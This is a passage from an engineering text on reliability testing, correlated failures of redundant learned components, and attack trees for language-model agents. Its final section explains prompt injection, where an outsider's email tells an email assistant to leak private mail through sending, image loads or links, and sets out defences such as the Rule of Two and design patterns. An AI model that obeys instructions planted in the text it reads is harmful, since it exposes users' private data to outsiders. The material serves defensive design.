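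If a test does match the operational profile, the engineer can work out how large it has to be. Suppose the model misses a person with probability *p*. It recognises one person with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* people in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The engineer wants a test that a model this bad would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, when *p* is small, the denominator is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. If the model recognises everyone in that many trials, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below *p*.

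The table applies this to the train doors, again assuming that they close on somebody 100,000 times a year. The last row is for doors with no pressure system, under the generous assumption that the camera and lighting are perfect.

| Part | Permitted failure probability | Trials without a failure | Time to collect them in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, backed by the pressure system | 2.4 in 1,000 | 1,250 | 5 days |
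| Pressure system | 2 in 100,000 | 150,000 | 18 months |
| Model on its own | 5 in 100 million | 60 million | 600 years |

The fault tree makes the model's requirement testable by placing a stricter requirement on the pressure system. The pressure system therefore needs more trials than the model, but they are easy to arrange. A machine that presses on a door every ten seconds would finish them in less than three weeks. The two test results support the target for the whole system only if the model and the pressure system fail independently, which separate tests cannot show.

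Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, estimate the misclassification risk of single detectors for driverless freight trains and combine the detectors in a redundant design. The resulting hazard rate is acceptable for some applications, under assumptions they call "not unreasonable".

A test that allows no misses will also often fail a good model. A model that misses 1 person in 1,000 is well within the limit, but has only a 29% chance of getting through 1,250 trials without a miss. A test of about 7,100 trials that allows ten misses gives the same 95% confidence, and this model would pass it about 90% of the time. The engineer has to choose the size of the test beforehand, because repeating the short test until the model passes would prove very little.

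The trials must also be independent. A camera can easily take 1,250 pictures of 50 people. If the model tends to recognise a person in all of their pictures or in none, those pictures provide little more evidence than 50 independent trials. Fifty trials without a miss support only a claim that the model misses fewer than 6 people in 100.

Even a properly random test can miss a small group. If one person in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, there is an 88% chance that 1,250 trials will include no wheelchair users. The railway therefore has to test wheelchair users separately, which takes another 1,250 trials if it sets the same limit for them. The total rises quickly if it does this for every group and every kind of weather.

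### When the target is too strict to test

Engineers met this problem long before trained models. Civil aircraft commonly have to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much testing could justify such a claim for software. They assumed an assessor who starts with no opinion about the program and sees it run for *t* hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for another *s* hours without one is then:

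*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor needs to have already seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

An assessor can start with a more favourable opinion but has to justify it, and a developer's good record helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced ten successful programs out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next will be a failure. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because the next program may not resemble the earlier ones.

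*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by calculating how long the tests would take. If a system is allowed one failure per billion ten-hour flights, the expected time to see a failure when testing one copy is more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces this to 114 years.

They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 months instead of a million years. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't run through them much faster than they would arrive in a real flight.

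The model for the train doors is closer to the exception. A computer that takes a tenth of a second per picture could test the model on 60 million pictures in ten weeks. Getting the pictures is the hard part, because they must show people as they really appear in the doorway and be labelled correctly. If a picture of a person is labelled "empty", the test counts a miss as a success. With a limit of one miss in 20 million, a handful of wrong labels could make a model that fails the requirement appear to pass.

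In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about software in general. Faster computers had made very long tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the method for judging whether an answer is correct. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, on the reliability anyone could show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

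Aviation engineers have usually given software no failure probability and instead used stricter development methods for more critical programs. Pai expects regulators to require probabilities for learned components, and shows how a fault tree could supply one. His example is a system that warns pilots on the ground when they approach a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are also looking out for signs, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. The fault tree allows a missed sign on 4 in 10,000 flights, and Pai halves this because an aircraft passes two signs per flight on average. If the resulting 2 in 10,000 applies to each sign, the 3/*p* rule requires 15,000 signs without a miss.

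The detector gets 12 pictures of each sign, so its limit per picture can be much looser. Suppose the system gives a warning if the detector finds the sign in at least six of them. If misses were independent, the detector could miss the sign in about one picture in eight and still meet the target. But if low sun hides the sign in one picture, it probably hides it in the next, so the true limit would be stricter.

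### An underwater vehicle

Dong and Huang give the most complete worked example, from listing hazards to estimating a model's failure rate. They studied an underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as oil pipelines and wind farm power cables. They tested it in a simulated tank with six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage.

They began with what the vehicle must do, such as keep a safe distance from the equipment it inspects, and then used HAZOP guidewords to find how it might fail. Applying "wrong value" to the data passed from the object detector to the route planner, they identified misclassification as a cause and erratic steering, an unsafe distance or a collision as consequences. The countermeasures included guidance by sound, a minimum reliability for the classifier, and staying farther away when the classifier is uncertain.

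A HAZOP table is hard to turn directly into a fault tree because one deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and Huang therefore wrote out chains of events first. One chain starts with a misclassified object and leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. It became one path in the fault tree whose top event is that loss, and gates connect it to the other paths.

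The next step would have been to give the top event a target and divide it among the leaves. Dong and Huang suggested basing the target on the human divers and remote operators who would otherwise do the work, but data on how well these people perform was lacking. Without a target for the top event, the tree sets no limit for the classifier. They call on the industry to start collecting the data.

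They could still estimate how often the classifier fails. Their method divides the possible inputs into small cells, and multiplies the share of use that falls in each cell by the failure rate there:

failure rate = (use of cell 1 × failure rate in cell 1) + (use of cell 2 × failure rate in cell 2) + …

The calculation is the same as for the two stations, but with thousands of cells instead of adults and children. The program finds the failure rate in a cell by generating many slightly different inputs and counting the model's mistakes.

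They first tried it on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The model was wrong on 1.8% of the test points. The average failure rate was 0.30% when all cells counted equally and 0.49% when they were weighted by use. The weighted rate was higher because the mistakes were concentrated near the boundary between the two classes, where many of the points also fell.

For pictures, there are far too many cells to check them all, so the method compresses each picture to a few numbers, estimates how common similar pictures are, and checks only a sample of cells. The table shows two models that Dong and Huang trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Adversarial training means training on pictures altered to cause mistakes.

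| Training | Test error | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| Adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The ordinary model looks better on the test but much worse by the new estimate. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how often slightly altered pictures occur in use. The same pattern appeared with the underwater vehicle, where adversarial training lowered the average detection score from 0.92 to 0.85 (out of 1) but also lowered the estimated failure rate. The score for the docking cage fell more than the average, from 0.91 to 0.71, which would matter a great deal to a vehicle trying to dock.

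The estimates rest on seven assumptions:

- Inputs with different correct answers are always some minimum distance apart, and the data show what it is.
- The data represent the operational profile.
- All inputs in a cell have the same correct answer.
- The model does better than random guessing in every cell.
- All inputs in a cell are equally likely.
- The estimates for use and failure rates are independent of one another.
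- When the method checks only a sample of cells, the sampling causes nearly all of the uncertainty.

Dong and Huang acknowledge that several of these assumptions may be false. Engineers usually collect a similar number of training examples of each kind, regardless of how often each kind occurs in use. Real changes in a picture, such as glare or murky water, are also not equally likely.

The fourth assumption is the most worrying for safety. If a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the model's own most common answer as the correct one. Suppose it were used for the train doors, and the model always reported an empty doorway when a wheelchair user was there. The method would record "empty" as correct and count the cell as almost free of failures. For pictures, the method covers only cells around those in the dataset, so if the dataset has no pictures of wheelchair users, it leaves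 them out. Dong and Huang suggest having people label more of the data where the model may do very badly, but someone first has to suspect where that is.

### Estimates since 2025

Newer methods drop some of these assumptions, especially the assumption that a single failure probability is enough. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate probability for each situation. Its test covered eight situations, each a combination of rain, wind and time of day, over 5,000 simulated cycles of operation.

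*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) keeps missed objects and false reports separate, as the trees for the emergency brake do. In its method, assessors who can't fully justify their opinion before testing consider every opinion compatible with what they know, and use the one that gives the claim the least support. However, the method assumes that the operational profile is stable.

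For language models, engineers also have to decide what counts as one trial. In Zhao's example, a customer-service model may take several messages to settle a billing dispute. A mistake in one message can affect the next, so 1,250 replies are not 1,250 independent trials. Some failures are also a matter of degree, and the person or program judging them can be wrong. Zhao proposes a research programme on these problems, but nobody has yet tested it as a whole.

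*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the older definition of reliability to these models, defining it as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. A model that fails at one task in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure, if the tasks are independent and come from the operational profile.

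*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) extends this to several language-model agents working together. It combines each agent's test results using a rule for how the agents depend on one another, which serves the same purpose as the gates in a fault tree. Since a short record of past use is weak evidence of future use, the method allows for a range of operational profiles. This makes the result less precise than a single probability, but it better reflects the uncertainty about how the system will be used.

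### When someone chooses the inputs

All of these estimates weight each failure by how often its input occurs, but an attacker can choose the input. If the model fails to detect anyone wearing a coat with a certain pattern, and nobody happens to wear one, the pattern adds nothing to the average failure rate. An attacker who knows about the pattern can still wear it and make the model fail every time.

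*Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a sticker on a station platform that a train's detector always mistakes for an obstacle. The model could be right 99.99% of the time in tests, and the sticker would still stop every train. A longer random test wouldn't help much, because a program that searches for such a pattern may easily find one that never turns up by chance in 60 million trials.

Designers therefore measure how well a model resists attacks. They specify which changes an attacker may make, such as altering each pixel slightly, and search for the most damaging one. The share of pictures the model still gets right is its robust accuracy. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not raised robust accuracy much above 70% on a well-known benchmark.

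A designer can also measure how large a change has to be to fool the model. For one photograph in Dong and Huang's study, an attack program needed a change 11 times as large to fool the adversarially trained model as to fool the ordinary one. Some programs try to prove that no change up to a given size can succeed, but the one Dong and Huang tried could not prove this for any of their four models. Such measures also cover only the changes in the specification. A model that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone puts a sticker on the platform.

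Security certification has a similar gap. *SoK* (2026), a study of product evaluations under the international Common Criteria scheme, explains that evaluators test each claim on a list. The typical failures of a learned component are not on any list, because people discover them only by looking. It is still unclear what a certificate for a classifier should guarantee.

In an attack tree, the designer can replace the model's failure probability with the cost of making it fail. For an attacker who can pay that cost, the model's failure is certain. If an attacker makes the train-door model fail, the doors trap about 1 in 50,000 of the people they close on, the same rate as with a covered camera. That rate depends only on the pressure system and the override, so the railway can test it without knowing which pattern the attacker will use. The railway also has to make sure that the attacker cannot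 disable the pressure system.

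## Does redundancy still help when the redundant parts are learned?

The original calculation for the train doors multiplied the failure rates of the vision and pressure systems as if the two failed independently. The general rule for an AND gate is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given that A has occurred)

If A and B are independent, the last factor is P(B). If B always fails when A does, the factor is 1, and the second part adds no protection.

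### Common-cause failure

Physical parts often fail together because of a flood, a power cut or a mistake that a technician repeats on each of them. An analyst who knows the shared cause can put it in the fault tree as the same leaf under both branches, which makes it a cut set by itself.

For shared causes that nobody has identified, engineers often use the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures also disables its twin. If each part fails with probability *p*, the probability that both fail is:

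β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

Suppose the doors have two pressure sensors that each fail once in 100,000 uses. If the failures were independent, both sensors would fail together once in 10 billion uses. If β is 5%, meaning that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both fail together about once in 2 million uses. The second sensor then makes failure about 20 times rarer, rather than the 100,000 times rarer it would be if the failures were independent.

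Engineers can estimate β for pumps and valves from maintenance records. β is 1 for two copies of a trained model that receive the same picture, because they make the same mistakes. Training a second model separately may not help much either. *Planning for Mistakes* warns that models trained on the same data tend to rely on the same misleading correlations.

### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers had a similar idea in the 1970s and 1980s. Separate teams would each write a version of the same program, and a voter would take the majority answer. Airbus used two versions to control the slats and flaps of the A310. Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the versions disagreed. Supporters assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

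In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

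The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such cases, given the programs' individual failure rates. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times. If their failures had been independent, about two would be expected, so the overlap did not come from students sharing a classroom. Some programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot one of the two cases.

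The programmers were students and the programs were short, so the result may not apply exactly to industry. But the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

Redundancy still helped. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that voting systems made from three of the programs were, on average, about ten times as reliable as the single programs. But some voting systems were less reliable than some single programs, so the average gain is not guaranteed for a particular system.

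### Why separate work produces joint failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can fail together even if their authors work entirely separately. Imagine all the programs that people might write for a task. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of those programs that get it wrong. This is the input's difficulty. The derivation takes four steps, where E means the average over the inputs that occur in use:

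1. A program picked at random fails on a random input with probability E[θ].
2. On one particular input *x*, two programs picked separately both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
3. On a random input, both therefore fail with probability E[θ²].
4. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The result is:

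P(both fail) = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure is a sign that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

The same reasoning applies to trained models. Suppose 1% of pictures are hard, and two separately trained models each fail on 10% of the hard pictures, independently of each other, and on no others. Both then fail on 10% × 10% = 1% of the hard pictures, which is 1 picture in 10,000. Each model's overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so if their failures were independent across all pictures, both would fail on only 1 picture in a million. The second model catches 90% of the first one's mistakes, rather than the 99.9% it would catch if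 that were true.

Even this may be optimistic, because it assumes the models fail independently on the hard pictures. If both have learned to look for pavements, they may fail on the same pictures.

Adding versions helps less than it would if the versions failed independently. In a hypothetical example, Eckhardt and Lee gave each program a failure rate of about 1 in 5,000 and used a majority vote. With independent failures, five versions were enough to get the system's failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen. If more than half of all possible programs get an input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to get that input wrong.

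Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation figure could describe errors whose overlap varies by input. That is a reason to be careful with the beta factor for learned components. It averages over all inputs, but the overlap may be almost complete for wheelchair users and negligible for everyone else.

### The train doors again

Inputs that are hard for a camera may also be hard for a very different sensor. Suppose that sometimes only the strap of a bag a passenger is wearing is caught in the doorway. The strap is so thin that the vision model overlooks it and the door can close on it without much pressure. Because of such cases, the pressure system fails 1% of the time when the vision system has missed someone.

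| | Independent failures | With thin objects |
|---|---|---|
| Vision system fails | 1.11 in 1,000 | 1.11 in 1,000 |
| Pressure system fails, over all closings on a person | 2 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Pressure system fails when vision has failed | 2 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Both fail, per billion closings on a person | 22.2 | 11,100 |
| Trapped passengers per billion, including the override | 122.2 | 11,200 |
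| Trapped passengers at this railway | One every 80 years | About one a year |

The joint risk is 500 times as high, although neither system's own failure rate has changed. Just over half of the pressure system's failures now coincide with a vision system failure. Testing each system separately would not reveal this overlap. A second pressure sensor of the same kind would probably miss the strap too.

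The main contributor to the risk has also changed. The override accounted for 82% of the original risk but less than 1% of the new risk, so an engineer who relied on the original figures would work on the wrong part of the door.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Companies increasingly use language models to check the work of other language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models share errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

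These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two models fail together. They matter when a system compares two answers to find mistakes, because two identical wrong answers look like confirmation. Kim and colleagues found this effect when one model marked another's work. The marker gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

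More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One possible reason is that better models no longer make the easy, varied mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on questions that mislead all of them.

Correlated errors also appear in numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough estimates of unknown quantities. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 by measures less sensitive to extreme values.

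That study also resembles Eckhardt and Lee's model. Repeated answers from one model varied almost independently around its average answer to each question, but different models' averages were wrong in the same direction. Asking each model more times therefore removes the random variation but not the shared error.

Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same pattern, since they make every model look wrong at once. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers in the key. Removing those questions changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause.

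Buying the second model from another company seems to help only a little. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. In the study of rough estimates, models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that two 2026 studies also repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents and found substantial joint failure.

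### Voting, alarms and the failure of every model

Whether shared errors make a system fail depends on the gate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) took a majority vote among 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

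At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models were detectors and any one of them could stop a door, the system would fail only when all 15 did, which would be 1.6% of the time. This is much better than the best single model, but far worse than 15 independent models would do. Even if each independent model were wrong half the time, all 15 would be wrong together on only about one question in 33,000. A system that lets any model raise the alarm also has the false alarms of all 15.

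Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails at once. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, gave wrong answers to 17 of 330 mathematics questions (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few questions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 could also be errors in the answer key.

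Chen also proved that the pairwise correlations of three or more models cannot determine how often they all fail. Suppose two fair coins are tossed. Detector A fails if the first lands heads, detector B fails if the second lands heads, and detector C fails if the coins match. Any two detectors fail together a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, because two heads always match. If C instead fails when the coins differ, each pair still fails together a quarter of the time, but all three never do. Engineers who rely on three layers therefore have to test all three together.

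### Unlike sensors and unlike methods

The best reply to these results is that engineers can choose parts that find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, θA and θB, and the result becomes:

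P(both fail) = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the two fail together less often than if they were independent. For example, if a camera misses people only in the dark and a second detector misses them only in bright sunlight, the two never miss the same person.

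This shows what is possible, but not that a particular pair achieves it. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation in data from Knight and Leveson's programs. They cite a negative correlation from another experiment but call that case rather contrived.

Chen compared groups of current language models of similar quality and found that a group with less correlated errors did better than repeated answers from one model. But combining models rarely beat the best single one unless the system had a good way to choose which model to trust on each question.

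The case for combining different kinds of sensor still rests mainly on engineering judgement. *Planning for Mistakes* recommends combining cameras with radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and thermal imaging, but cites no measurements of how often they miss the same object. Engineers can reasonably expect darkness to affect a pressure sensor less than a camera. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that using different sensors protects mainly against physical faults, and that the software behind them can still share design faults. For example, if engineers label radar data by looking at the camera's pictures, anyone they overlook will be unlabelled in both sets of training data.

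Methods without learned components may offer more independence. Ghanem argues that conventional program analysers and mathematical proofs, for the kinds of fault they cover, do not share a language model's blind spots. These methods can still check a program against the wrong specification.

A second part that differs from the first is not enough if it performs poorly. Suppose the model that fails on 10% of the hard pictures is paired with a detector that misses 20% of people at random. Their failures are independent, but they fail together on 2 pictures in 10,000, twice as often as the two similar models in the earlier example.

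An adversary can also search for inputs that defeat several layers at once.

### Requirements for redundant parts

An engineer who wants to multiply two failure rates should therefore have to justify doing so. Aviation already has a similar rule. Fenn and colleagues explain that a complex function may meet a less strict development standard if a backup or monitor meets the strictest one. If designers use a backup, they must show that it is sufficiently independent of the function. A monitor that checks a trained model may itself be a trained model, or may receive its input through the same processing software. The engineer has to look for these connections as well as for shared power supplies and training data.

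Evidence of diversity makes joint failures less likely but does not show how often they happen. For extremely reliable systems, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at all. The train doors have a less extreme target, and the general rule for an AND gate makes it easier to test. The railway allows both safety systems to fail together 0.5 times in 10 million. The vision system fails 1.11 times in 1,000, so the requirement for the pressure system becomes:

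0.00000005 ÷ 0.00111 = 0.000045

The pressure system must not fail in more than 4.5 of every 100,000 cases that the vision system misses. By the 3/*p* rule, showing that it meets this limit takes about 67,000 trials without a failure, all with people or objects that the vision system misses. Only about 111 such cases a year would occur in service, so the railway has to recreate them at a test door. If the pressure system fails in 1% of them, 300 trials would probably reveal the problem, compared with about 270,000 trials using people chosen at random.

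When one language model reviews a program written by another, Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which the reviewer misses the writer's mistakes by the rate at which it misses mistakes from an independent source. If those rates are 30% and 10%, the ratio is 3, and three times as many mistakes get through as multiplication predicts. The comparison is fair only if the independent mistakes are of the same kind and not inherently easier to find.

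The requirements for the doors could then be:

- The pressure system fails on no more than 4.5 in 100,000 of the occasions when the vision system has missed someone.
- The tests of this limit include straps, fingers, small children and every other kind of case that the model is known to miss.
- No power supply, software or other shared part can disable both systems.
- The railway repeats the joint test whenever it retrains the model or changes the sensor.

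The railway can collect cases for the test by recording each time the pressure sensor stops a door that the vision system had classified as clear. But these records include only the people the pressure sensor detected. To find those both systems missed, staff also have to watch a random sample of the video.

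## How does an attack tree set requirements for a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next, such as searching a mailbox or sending a message, and ordinary software carries out the decision. The actions available to the model are called its tools. The model on the train doors can only miss someone or report someone who is not there, but an agent's model can write any message and use its tools in any order, so nobody can list all the harmful things it might do. An analyst can still derive requirements by assuming that the model has failed and asking what else must be true for harm to follow.

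### Instructions and data in one text

Suppose a user asks an email assistant what the plumber said. The software puts the developer's instructions, the user's question and the plumber's email into a single text and gives it to the model. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that markers show where each part begins, but the model still processes everything as one sequence. If the email contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if the user had given it.

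This is prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in the model's input so that the model follows the outsider's instructions. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", the failure to separate instructions from data. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which a database treats data as a command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) distinguishes prompt injection, whose victim here is the email assistant's user, from jailbreaking, in which someone directly tricks a model into saying something embarrassing.

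A model that follows instructions in an email is doing what it was designed to do. This is closer to a command fault, in which a part works properly on a wrong signal, than to a broken part such as a stuck valve. Under the No Miracles Rule, the analyst should not count on the model to ignore an instruction.

Developers train models to ignore such instructions, and companies sell filters that look for them. Willison distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks. If each attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 99.4% chance that at least one will. Attackers can also adapt to a filter. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which adaptive attacks got past twelve defences, most of which had been reported to let almost no attacks through.

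### Assuming that the model obeys

An outsider can use the assistant to steal private mail only if four things are true:

- Private mail reaches an outsider (AND)
  - U: the model reads untrusted text, meaning text that an outsider could have written
  - M: the model obeys an instruction in that text
  - D: the model can read private mail
  - X: there is a channel through which data can leave

If multiplication stands for AND, with 1 for true and 0 for false, the tree is:

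leak = U × M × D × X

The analyst now sets M to 1:

leak = U × D × X

Nobody can guarantee a model that never obeys an outsider, so the path set {M} disappears and the minimal cut set shrinks from four events to three, {U, D, X}. The remaining path sets are {U}, {D} and {X}, so removing any one of these three conditions prevents the leak, however the attacker words the email.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" (2025) is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which drew on his work, lets an agent have at most two of three similar properties within a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to communicate externally or change something. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves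 its actions.

Meta's last property is broader than Willison's. If an email makes the assistant delete invoices, no data is stolen, so Willison's trifecta does not cover the attack. In an attack tree, deletion needs its own top event, with a cut set of untrusted text and a tool that can delete mail.

Setting M to 1 ignores a model's resistance to attacks, even though a model that resists most of them would leak less often. But it also means the requirements do not depend on which model the assistant uses. A developer who has removed X can therefore replace the language model without redoing this part of the analysis, whereas the railway had to repeat its joint test whenever it retrained the door model.

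### Removing one condition

Meta describes a way to remove each condition from a hypothetical email assistant. All three cost the user something.

| Condition | Requirement | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| U | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders. | Summaries of mail from strangers |
| D | The assistant has no access to private mail or other sensitive data. | Answers that draw on earlier mail |
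| X | The assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. | Automatic replies to strangers |

Each condition can have a tree of its own. A trusted friend might forward a stranger's text, for example, so the list of trusted senders does not fully remove U. X is an OR gate with several inputs:

- X: data can leave (OR)
  - The assistant can send a message
  - The assistant can request a web page
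  - The user's screen automatically loads an image from an address in the assistant's answer
  - The user clicks a link in the answer

A developer who blocks only outgoing mail leaves three cut sets intact. Willison warns that a tool can pass data out in almost limitless ways, so this list is probably incomplete. It may be easier to block all outgoing traffic and then permit particular destinations.

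The requirements also have to cover combinations of tools, not just each tool separately. Dongol gives the example of an email-summarising agent that is safe if it can only read the inbox or only fetch web pages, but leaks data if it can do both. Requirements on combinations are hard to enforce when users connect tools from different suppliers themselves, as the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking tools to models, encourages them to do.

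The order of events matters as well. An assistant can safely send a holiday notice and then read strangers' mail, provided it can no longer send anything. Dongol compares three moments for withdrawing the ability to send, for an assistant that reads an outsider's email and then a secret:

- After it has read both, it may already have sent the secret.
- Between the two, it may already have sent something private that it remembered from an earlier session.
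- Before it reads the email, it can send nothing on the outsider's behalf.

Meta allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web and then open private files if it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them. This sequence is Dongol's middle case, so it is safe only if the agent has no private data in memory while browsing.

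### When nobody attacks

The model can also send private mail to the wrong person by mistake. Let E be the event that it makes such a mistake without any outside instruction. With addition for OR, the tree becomes:

leak = (U × M + E) × D × X

If the analyst sets both M and E to 1, the expression in brackets is true whether or not the model reads untrusted text. That leaves:

leak = D × X

The minimal cut set is now {D, X}, and {U} is no longer a path set. An assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders satisfies the Rule of Two, but it can still attach the wrong file to a reply. Meta says its rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or hallucinations.

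An agent can do serious damage by mistake. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for assessing the risks of agents, describes a developer who asks an agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out "unpaid". The command cancels every old booking, customers get false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund completed transactions. *MATRA* rates this risk at 6 on a scale from 1 to 9. Giving the agent read-only access reduces the rating to 3, but then the developer has to cancel the unpaid bookings some other way.

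Setting E to 1 is much more conservative than setting M to 1, because an attacker searches for an email that the model will obey and can then reuse it, whereas nobody searches for a request that makes the model attach the wrong file. E is more like a basic event in a fault tree, and an engineer can try to give it a probability. Suppose the assistant sends 5,000 messages a year and wrongly discloses something in 1 out of 50,000. That averages one leak every ten years, which the user of a personal mailbox might accept. By the 3/*p* rule, however, supporting that figure takes 150,000 realistic trials without a mistake.

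With M set to 1 and E left as a basic event, the minimal cut sets are {U, D, X} and {E, D, X}. This choice seems reasonable when a mistake would affect one person and the developer has test data. Setting E to 1 as well makes more sense if one wrong action could expose a whole customer database.

Taken literally, {D, X} rules out any assistant that both reads private mail and sends replies. The developer could avoid this by narrowing D to "the model can read mail unrelated to this reply" and X to "the model can send to someone the user has not chosen". An assistant can answer mail without either ability.

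### Designs that keep an agent useful

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, look for agents that can read untrusted text and still do useful work. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read such text, the text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

| Design | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
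|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text. | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no. | Make the answer for its own document wrong |
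| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. Another reads the text but has no tools. | Change what the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program for the task, which then handles the untrusted text. | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its answer. | Influence the action taken before the removal |

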